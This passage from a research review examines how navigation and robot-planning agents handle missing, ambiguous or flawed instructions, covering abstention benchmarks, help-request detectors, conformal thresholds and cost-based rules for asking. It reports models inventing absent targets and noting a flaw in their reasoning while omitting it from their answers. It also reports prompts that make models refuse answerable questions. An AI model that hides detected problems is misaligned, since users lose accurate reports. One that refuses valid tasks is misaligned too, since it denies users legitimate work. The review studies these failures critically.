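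| Preference dependence | Whether a painting is beautiful | 15.1 | 13.4 | 75.2 |
| All | | 42.8 | 22.2 | 91.2 |

GPT-4o judged the answers and counted any concrete guess as a failure to abstain, even a heavily hedged one. The scores therefore measure only refusals.

The wording of a question may explain some of the differences between categories. "Who put the vase on the table?" sounds unanswerable to anyone who has only seen a video of the room. The teddy-bear question sounds ordinary, and the problem is visible only in the images.

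Training can make a model rely on such wording. After Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it abstained on 83% of unanswerable questions, up from 27%. But it did equally well when trained with random images, and a version trained on text alone reached 86%. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 85%. The trained model had apparently learned which questions sound unanswerable without learning to check the room.

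DUET could have learned a similar shortcut from VLN-NF, where GPT-3.5 rewrote the false instructions and people wrote the sound ones. A classifier given only the instructions could test this. If it could tell the two kinds apart, DUET might have made some of its correct decisions without relying on its search.

Prompting has a different drawback, because it also makes models decline answerable questions. When told that a question might require abstention, the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B abstained on 75.9% of unanswerable questions, up from 28.6%. But the share of its refusals that were justified fell from 76.9% to 56.8%, and its overall accuracy in deciding whether to answer stayed at about 60%. With a more detailed prompt, an exploring agent declined almost every question, including the answerable ones, much like an agent that reports NOT-FOUND before searching.

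Unanswerable questions also disrupted exploration. When the researchers changed the questions but kept the same target objects, an agent's success in reaching the target or a suitable viewpoint fell from 77.2% to 61.4%. In 100 successful episodes, the changed question shortened the agent's path 40 times and lengthened it 44 times.

### Objects missing from a single picture

Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, tested newer models as planners for a robot with a gripper. Each model received one picture and an instruction, such as "Give me the rubber duck" when no duck was in view. On 1,250 instructions with a missing object, the models abstained at very different rates:

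| Model | Abstained |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 47.7% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 31.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.4% |

No model abstained more than 6% of the time when several objects matched the instruction. These models are therefore better at reporting a missing object than an ambiguous one, but most still produced a plan for the missing object in more than half of the cases.

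Some of those plans were plainly wrong. Across all types of faulty instruction, an automated analysis found 430 cases in which GPT-5.4 invented a target, such as a red card that was not in the picture. In another 287, it planned to search for the object and then carry out the task. These search plans are harder to call failures, because the prompt described the robot as able to move around, and a duck missing from the picture might be just to the left. In VLN-NF, the agent should search before it reports anything.

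More reasoning made the models less likely to abstain. GPT-5.4 Mini abstained on 12.7% of the missing-object instructions without extra reasoning and on 4.6% at the highest reasoning level. Yeke and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning helps the model come up with a plausible plan or workaround. Wu and colleagues saw a similar decline in the larger Qwen3-VL models, from 31.3% to 21.7% for the 32-billion-parameter model.

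A prompt that listed reasons to abstain raised GPT-5.4 Mini's overall rate from 15.4% to 88.3%, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6's from 18.2% to 90.8%. But all the instructions in this test were faulty, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. Without sound instructions for comparison, the test can't show whether the prompt also caused the excessive caution that Wu and colleagues found.

### Whether models notice a flaw and say nothing

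A model may comply with a faulty instruction because it failed to detect the flaw, or because it detected the flaw but did not report it. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these causes in nine multimodal models, which take both images and text. They used 654 pictures, each with an instruction that contained a hidden flaw. In 142 cases, the instruction named an object that was not in the picture, such as a frying pan on the front burner of an empty stove. The other cases involved several matching objects, contradictory information or an impossible task.

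The researchers first gave the models the instruction alone, then asked them directly whether the named object was present. The table shows how often five of the models identified that the object was missing, in per cent.

| Model | Missing object, unprompted | Missing object, asked directly | All flaws, unprompted | All flaws, asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 28.2 | 96.5 | 31.5 | 83.5 |
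| GPT-4o | 44.4 | 90.1 | 35.4 | 65.1 |
| o4-mini | 21.1 | 97.9 | 34.7 | 90.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 62.7 | 96.5 | 40.4 | 62.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34.5 | 89.4 | 33.8 | 63.8 |

The direct questions are easier than they look because the correct answer is always "no" for missing objects and always "yes" for contradictions. A model that tends to answer "no" would therefore do very well on missing objects. The small Qwen2.5-VL-7B shows this pattern, scoring 96.5% on missing objects and 3.3% on contradictions. But o3 and o4-mini scored well in all four categories, so they could evidently detect most of the flaws when asked about them directly.

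Yan and colleagues asked the models to write their reasoning and final answer separately, to check whether the reasoning identified problems that the answer left out. GPT-4o identified the flaw in 40.9% of its reasoning texts but in only 17.7% of its answers. The researchers attribute such gaps to training that favours compliance. The request for a "final answer" may also have led the model to mention the flaw only in its reasoning.

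For missing objects, however, the gap was small. GPT-4o mentioned them in its reasoning about 5 percentage points more often than in its answers, and o3 mentioned them no more often. The large gaps came mainly from contradictions, such as a product page with one brand in the title and another in the specifications. GPT-4o's gap for contradictions was 37.5 points. When these models plan to wash a frying pan that isn't there, they seem mostly to have failed to check for it. These results do not rule out suppression, because written reasoning may not include everything a model has registered.

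The researchers also tried three ways to get models to voice doubts. One of them, a prompt that described the model as cautious and told it to put correctness before compliance, raised overall detection by about 15 points for o3 and GPT-4o but lowered it by 5 points for o4-mini. With this prompt, o3's detection of missing objects rose from 28.2% to 50.7%.

Letting the models ask a question instead of answering raised GPT-4o's overall score from 35.4% to 58.2%, but raised o3's only from 31.5% to 32.8%. The o3 model asked in only 13.8% of cases, though 98.9% of its questions concerned the hidden flaw.

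Finally, the researchers required the models to ask a question every time, and the score rose to 94.6% for o3 and 96.3% for GPT-4o. This shows that the models can ask about the right thing when they have to ask something, but not that they can tell when a question is necessary, because every instruction in the test had a flaw. A household robot under the same rule would also ask about the frying pan when it is in plain view on the stove.

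## Detecting that information is missing and asking for it

To ask only when necessary, an agent has to detect when the instruction and camera images are not enough to determine its next move. Abraham and colleagues built a detector that estimates when the agent lacks information but does not identify what is missing. They added it to DUET and HAMT and tested both on R2R-ULN routes, half with full instructions and half with short ones.

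### Two rooms with French doors

In one episode, the short instruction is "Go into the room with the French doors." The full version also directs the agent left at a doorway leading to the stairs and around the right side of a rail. At the fourth step, two rooms with French doors are in DUET's view, and the short instruction fits both.

Abraham and colleagues ran this episode with four detectors. At every step, the detector determines whether DUET makes its own move or requests the best one from an oracle helper. With two older detectors, DUET entered the nearer room, the wrong one, with high confidence. With a version of the new detector, it requested help twice and reached the goal. The fourth detector, based on a conformal threshold, triggered a request at every step, so the helper chose the whole route.

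The episode is easier than many because both rooms are in view, so the images reveal the ambiguity.

### Why confident errors escape the action scores

One of the detectors that failed here was trained on the entropy of the navigator's action scores. AIUTA also uses entropy to measure the uncertainty of its yes-or-no answers. If DUET gives two doors probabilities of 0.5 each, the entropy is 1, compared with 0.29 for probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05.

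Low entropy means that the network assigns most of the probability to one door, but the instruction may not be the reason. DUET may score the nearer room much higher because it fills more of the image or because similar moves were usually right in training, even though the instruction fits the other room equally well.

The entropy-based detector triggered a request for help at only 15% of DUET's wrong moves and 8% of HAMT's. HAMT makes many of its errors with high confidence, so the training labels marked those moves as certain. The detector still triggered requests in about half of HAMT's episodes, but at the wrong moments. With this help, HAMT's SPL was 38.4%, hardly more than the 37.7% expected without it (the average of its scores on full and short instructions).

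Some methods for adapting an agent to a new building train it to lower its entropy. According to *Asking Less, Adapting Better* (2026), this can spread errors through the whole walk, presumably because the training rewards confident choices whether or not they are correct. The paper's method instead asks people for feedback on walks in which the entropy fluctuates strongly.

### Comparing the instruction with the path

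The new detector ignores the action scores. It receives the instruction, the places visited so far and the place that the navigator wants to visit next. An attention network then compares every word with every place:

$$\text{Attention} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{I P^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) P$$

The matrix I has a row of numbers for each word, P has a row for each place, and d is the length of a row, here 768. The product of I and P gives a similarity for each pair of word and place. Softmax turns each word's similarities into weights, and the last multiplication gives each word a blend of the places, weighted toward those that match it best. The real network does this eight times in parallel, with different learned versions of I and P. A final layer produces one score for "certain" and one for "uncertain", and the agent asks for help if the second is higher.

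The doorway, the stairs and the rail in the full French doors instruction all correspond to places on the route, but nothing in the short version corresponds to the first part of the walk. The network can in principle detect this mismatch even when DUET scores one move far above the others.

To train the detector, Abraham and colleagues needed a label for every step, but nobody had marked where the instructions lack information, so they tried two substitutes. Path labels mark a step as uncertain if the navigator's proposed move differs from the reference path. Text labels use Fine-Grained R2R, a dataset that splits each instruction into segments and assigns every place on the route to one of them. A step counts as uncertain if its segment is missing from the instruction the agent received.

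They also pretrained one version on about 11,400 training routes to find the part of an instruction that belongs to each move, then trained it on path labels. This is the version that succeeded in the French doors episode.

Because the labels are based on the text, the detector could do well by recognising short instructions, without looking at the path. A full instruction contains all its segments, so every step counts as certain, while a short one lacks most of them. The detector's behaviour is consistent with this shortcut. With DUET, it asked for help in 79% of episodes with short instructions and 26% with full ones. The rates were nearly the same with HAMT (79% and 27%), even though HAMT takes different paths and makes more mistakes. Abraham and colleagues criticised the classifier of Feng and colleagues for reading only the text, but their own detector may depend on the text almost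 as much.

### Conformal prediction

The conformal threshold comes from a statistical method that *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied to robots that plan with a language model. The paper's system, KnowNo, handles instructions such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The language model lists four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model then assigns each option a probability by answering a multiple-choice question about which step is right.

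These probabilities may be far too high or too low, so the designer first collects scenarios with known answers. Suppose there are 99 of them, and the designer wants the robot to keep the right option in 90% of new scenarios. The designer sorts the 99 probabilities that the model gave to the right options and uses the tenth lowest, say 0.20, as the threshold. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.20. If the new scenario is of the same kind as the others, the probability of its right option is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so it falls below the threshold at most 10% of the time.

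If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both pass the threshold and the robot asks which one to use. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.10, only the plastic bowl passes and the robot goes ahead. The threshold is lower for a model that is often confidently wrong in the collected scenarios, so more options pass and the robot asks more often. Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo needed 10 to 24% less help than the methods they compared it with.

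The guarantee depends on the person answering correctly and on new scenarios resembling the old ones. It is also an average, so if one instruction in ten is ambiguous, the robot could fail on most of the ambiguous ones and still meet a 90% target.

An early mistake on a route changes everything the agent sees later, so Ren and colleagues treat a whole sequence as one case for calibration and use the lowest probability the model gave to a correct option at any step. *ENCP* (2026) applies calibration over whole episodes to four navigation models on R2R and REVERIE, and uses the number of candidate moves not ruled out to decide when to ask a simulated helper.

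Abraham and colleagues tested a simpler version, which compares only the probability of DUET's best move with a threshold and does not count how many moves pass it. Its constant question-asking is therefore weak evidence against KnowNo's rule.

### "Balance" and F1

Precision is the share of questions that DUET asked when its own move would have been wrong. Recall is the share of wrong moves at which it asked. Abraham and colleagues combine the two as

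$$\text{Balance} = \frac{\text{Precision} - \text{Recall}}{\text{Precision} + \text{Recall}}$$

and treat values near 0 as best. A common alternative is F1, which is high only if both are high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{Precision} \times \text{Recall}}{\text{Precision} + \text{Recall}}$$

The table gives the results for DUET, with F1 calculated from the published figures. All columns except Balance are percentages.

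| Detector | Precision | Recall | Balance | F1 | SPL with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older attention-based detector | 72 | 11 | 0.73 | 19 | 52.1 |
| Entropy-based detector | 47 | 15 | 0.51 | 23 | 55.9 |
| New, path labels | 63 | 15 | 0.62 | 24 | 57.9 |
| New, path labels and pretraining | 63 | 18 | 0.57 | 27 | 58.1 |
| New, text labels | 38 | 39 | −0.02 | 38 | 75.2 |
| Conformal threshold | 36 | 99 | −0.46 | 53 | 96.4 |

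The new detector with text labels has by far the best Balance score. But a detector with 1% precision and 1% recall would have a perfect Balance of 0, even though it would miss nearly every error and nearly all its questions would be unnecessary.

The conformal threshold ranks first by F1. The ranking changes even more for HAMT, where the older attention-based detector has a worse Balance than all three new ones (an absolute value of 0.13, against 0.06 to 0.07) but a higher F1 (56%, against 42% to 54%).

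F1 is also flawed because it rewards constant questions. An agent that asks at every step has a recall of 100%, and its precision equals the share of moves that would have been wrong. If that share is 36%, its F1 is 53%, the same as the conformal threshold's, even though the agent detects nothing.

By the same comparison, the detector with text labels seems to find DUET's errors little better than chance. Its precision is 38%, while an agent that asked at randomly chosen steps would have about 36%. The comparison is rough because every answer changes the rest of the walk, and so the share of wrong moves.

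### When a question is worth asking

Neither measure includes what a question or an error costs. Suppose p is the probability that the agent will end up in the wrong place if it goes on, C is the cost of a wrong arrival, c is the cost of an interruption, and r is the probability that the answer prevents the error. A question is worth asking if

$$p \, r \, C > c$$

Suppose a robot delivers parcels in an office. A parcel left in the wrong room wastes 10 minutes of someone's time, a question takes 30 seconds, and the answers are always right (r = 1). The robot should then ask whenever its chance of error exceeds 0.5/10, or 5%. If two rooms fit the instruction equally well, its chance of error is 50% and the expected loss is 5 minutes, so asking saves 4.5 minutes on average. If its chance of error is 2%, the expected loss is only 12 seconds, and the robot should keep going without asking.

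If the person is in a meeting and loses 6 minutes to an interruption, the limit rises to 60%, and the robot should pick one of the two rooms without asking. If the person misremembers the room half the time, r is 0.5 and the original limit doubles to 10%.

The same reasoning applies to the detectors. Suppose 36 of every 100 moves would be wrong, roughly the share implied by the conformal threshold's precision. The table measures penalties in questions, treating a missed wrong move first as equal to two questions and then as equal to ten.

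| Detector for DUET | Questions | Wrong moves missed | Total cost, error = 2 questions | Total cost, error = 10 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 36 | 72 | 360 |
| Older attention-based detector | 6 | 32 | 70 | 325 |
| New, path labels and pretraining | 10 | 30 | 69 | 307 |
| New, text labels | 37 | 22 | 81 | 257 |
| Conformal threshold | 98 | 0.4 | 98 | 101 |

The conformal threshold is the best of the five when errors carry a large penalty, but when the penalty is small it is worse than never asking, despite its high F1. The detector with text labels has the best Balance but never ranks first, whatever the penalty. The calculation assumes the same share of wrong moves for every detector and the same penalty for every error, although DUET can sometimes go back and recover.

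### What the labels and the helper leave out

All these figures count departures from the reference path, because Abraham and colleagues used path labels for testing. Departures are an imperfect measure of missing information. If DUET follows a complete instruction incorrectly and turns the wrong way, the step still counts as uncertain. If two rooms have French doors and DUET picks the right one by chance, the step counts as certain, and a sensible question about which room was meant would count as a false alarm.

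Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AVERT-VLN*, reject distance from the reference path as a label because it counts a different route to the same goal as an error. They add that an agent can head for the wrong object and still be close to the reference path.

The oracle helper also makes the detectors look more useful than they are. It supplies the next move on the shortest path, so the agent never has to phrase a question or understand an answer. Whatever the reason for asking, a question raises SPL if DUET's own move would have been worse. The conformal threshold's SPL of 96.4% mostly reflects the helper's navigation. The older attention-based detector, which seldom asked, reached 52.1%, close to the 50.9% expected without help. SPL in this test therefore depends heavily on how many questions the agent asks, which the results table omits.

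### Calibration in newer agents

The rule for asking works only if the agent's estimate of p is right. In the parcel example, a robot that puts its chance of error at 1% when it is really 50% does not ask and loses 5 minutes on average. Confidence is calibrated if it matches the rate of success, so a robot should succeed in 95% of the cases in which it expresses 95% confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that the robot models tested were systematically overconfident in some directions of movement and underconfident in others. Averaging a model's confidence over several wordings of the same instruction consistently improved calibration.

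Calibration can also help an agent that has nobody to ask. *CPNav* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5 Nano, a small general-purpose model, score possible moves in searches for objects such as beds or chairs. It used 500 practice searches to choose a threshold that should keep a complete successful route available in at least 70% of new searches. The threshold was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a move with a very low score may still be part of the best route.

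During a search, the agent discards moves below the threshold. If none is left, it turns back and tries a branch that it passed earlier. Success rose from 81.0% to 86.0% in 200 episodes on one set of buildings and from 68.5% to 77.0% on another. The gain of ten episodes on the first set could be due to chance, but that is unlikely given the gains on both sets. Searching further is enough in this task because any bed or chair counts as correct. It would not be enough if two rooms matched the instruction and only one was correct.

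*Seek Before You Move* (2026) applies a similar idea to route instructions. The agent can look for more visual evidence before it moves, which takes less effort than asking a question when only one room in the house fits the instruction. During training, the researchers compare the outcome of looking first with the outcome of moving on directly from the same spot. The agent's success rate improved by 12.7% on R2R-CE and 7.5% on RxR-CE over the model it builds on.

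Darabi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *GroundControl* that an agent's confidence at single steps can remain high while it circles or drifts away from its goal. They instead score the whole walk, using a filter that predicts how the distance to the goal should shrink and detects deviations from that prediction. In 300 episodes with GPT-4o, this score ranked failures almost perfectly, far better than an entropy measure did.

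That comparison overstates the advance. The score uses the true distance to the goal, including the distance at the end of the walk, and an episode counts as a success if the agent gets within 1 metre. So the score already contains much of the answer it is supposed to predict. A robot in an unfamiliar building could not compute it, because the robot does not know how far away its goal is. The entropy measure reflects how varied the agent's actions were over the episode and does not use the model's probabilities.

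### Separate monitors and simple timers

Liu and colleagues trained a monitor that needs no such information, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters that runs alongside the navigator. It compares the instruction with the current image and up to eight earlier ones. If it classifies the agent as lost, the robot stops, and a person marks a point in the image or tells the robot to turn. To produce training examples, they made simulated agents head for the wrong objects or rooms, or keep searching when the next landmark was already in view.

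They tested the monitor on 2,190 moments from walks that people recorded for RxR. Half show someone who had got lost while following an instruction, and half show the person who had described that route while walking it. The monitor reached a recall of 63.4%, a precision of 56.1% and an F1 of 59.5%, the best recall and F1 of 18 models. But a program that always reported "lost" would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 66.7%. The monitor's figures imply that it reported "lost" at 63% of the lost moments and about 50% of the others.

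With human help, three navigators' success rates on R2R-CE rose by 6.8 to 14.5 percentage points. Liu and colleagues do not report how often the person had to step in, so the gains may come more from frequent help than from well-timed alarms. For the navigator with the largest gain, success weighted by path length (SPL) fell from 52.1% to 28.7%, which suggests long detours.

Counting the questions an agent asks makes it easier to see how much their timing matters. *Talk2Escape* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared several triggers for asking, using the same agent on 100 R2R-CE episodes. The helper typically gives the goal's direction and its distance in metres. The last column shows the number of questions per additional success.

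| When the agent gets help | Success rate | Questions | Questions per extra success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 48.8% | 0 | – |
| After returning to the same spot | 57.0% | 88 | 11 |
| When moving away from the goal | 66.0% | 279 | 16 |
| In either of these cases | 54.0% | 477 | 92 |
| Every five steps | 63.0% | 113 | 8 |
| When a human supervisor steps in | 74.5% | 105 | 4 |

Combining the two automatic triggers produced the most questions, but the success rate was 12 points lower than with the better trigger alone. Li and colleagues blame excessive questioning, which they believe disrupts the agent's memory of its route. If so, c in the rule above should include this disruption as well as the user's time.

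They conclude that moving away from the goal is the best automatic trigger. But this trigger requires the true distance to the goal, which a real robot does not have, and it also fires when the correct route temporarily leads away from the goal. A timer needs no detection and came within three episodes of this trigger while asking fewer than half as many questions. The human supervisor did best and asked slightly fewer questions than the timer, so good timing probably matters, though the person may also have given better answers.

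On a four-legged robot, help raised success from 40% to 62%. Again, a person watched the robot and decided when to help. The trial therefore tested how well the agent used help, but not whether it could detect when it needed help.

### Letting the agent choose its questions

*Ask to Evolve* (October 2026) presents EvoLife, a system that gives a general-purpose model tools for looking, moving, remembering places, stopping and asking a person for help. The model itself, rather than a separate detector, decides when to ask, and it writes the question in its own words.

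In simulation, a second copy of the model acts as the guide. It has access to the agent's position, the goal, the map and the shortest path, but answers only in words, using landmarks and relative directions. The agent may ask up to ten questions per task.

In one episode, the agent reached the end of a hallway with a wooden door on its left and a narrow archway ahead. It asked whether the door was its destination or it should continue through the archway. The guide ruled out the door and described a hallway lined with pictures beyond the arch. DUET failed to ask this kind of question in front of the French doors when it had the older detectors.

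The table shows the results on 100 R2R-CE episodes with ordinary instructions.

| Model | SR without questions | SR with questions | SPL without | SPL with | Questions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 86% | 100% | 63.7% | 82.2% | 1.66 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 55% | 98% | 39.5% | 70.8% | 3.21 |

GPT-6 Astra asked 166 questions and gained 14 successes, about 12 questions for each additional success. Many of the questions must have come in episodes that it would have completed anyway, although some of those questions probably shortened the walk. DeepSeek's model asked twice as often and almost caught up with GPT-6 Astra, so success with a guide is a poor measure of how well a model navigates by itself.

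Some of the questions only checked whether the agent had arrived. To measure their effect, the researchers repeated the analysis but ended each episode at the first such question, as if the agent had stopped there. Success fell from 100% to 90%, 4 points above the result without questions, which could be chance. SPL was 74.0%, still about 10 points higher than without questions, so directions along the way seem to have made the routes more direct. The test may understate the value of those directions, because an agent that could not ask whether it had arrived might have looked around a little longer before stopping.

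If the robot asks whether it has arrived, the user can correct a mistake that might otherwise go unnoticed. In the simulation, the guide always knows the answer, but a person at home could answer only if they could see where the robot was or recognise the place from its description.

These episodes do not show whether the agent can tell missing information from its own confusion, because the researchers removed nothing from the instructions. The researchers also do not report how many questions concerned a real ambiguity.

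EvoLife also stores the answers along with images and descriptions of the places. When GPT-6 Astra repeated the 100 tasks with these records but could not ask anything, it again succeeded every time, and its SPL rose to 93.3%. One answer can therefore help on several visits, but the repeated tasks had the same instructions and goals. If another person asks for the room with the French doors, the agent can see from the stored map that there are two such rooms, but the earlier answer may not apply to the new request.
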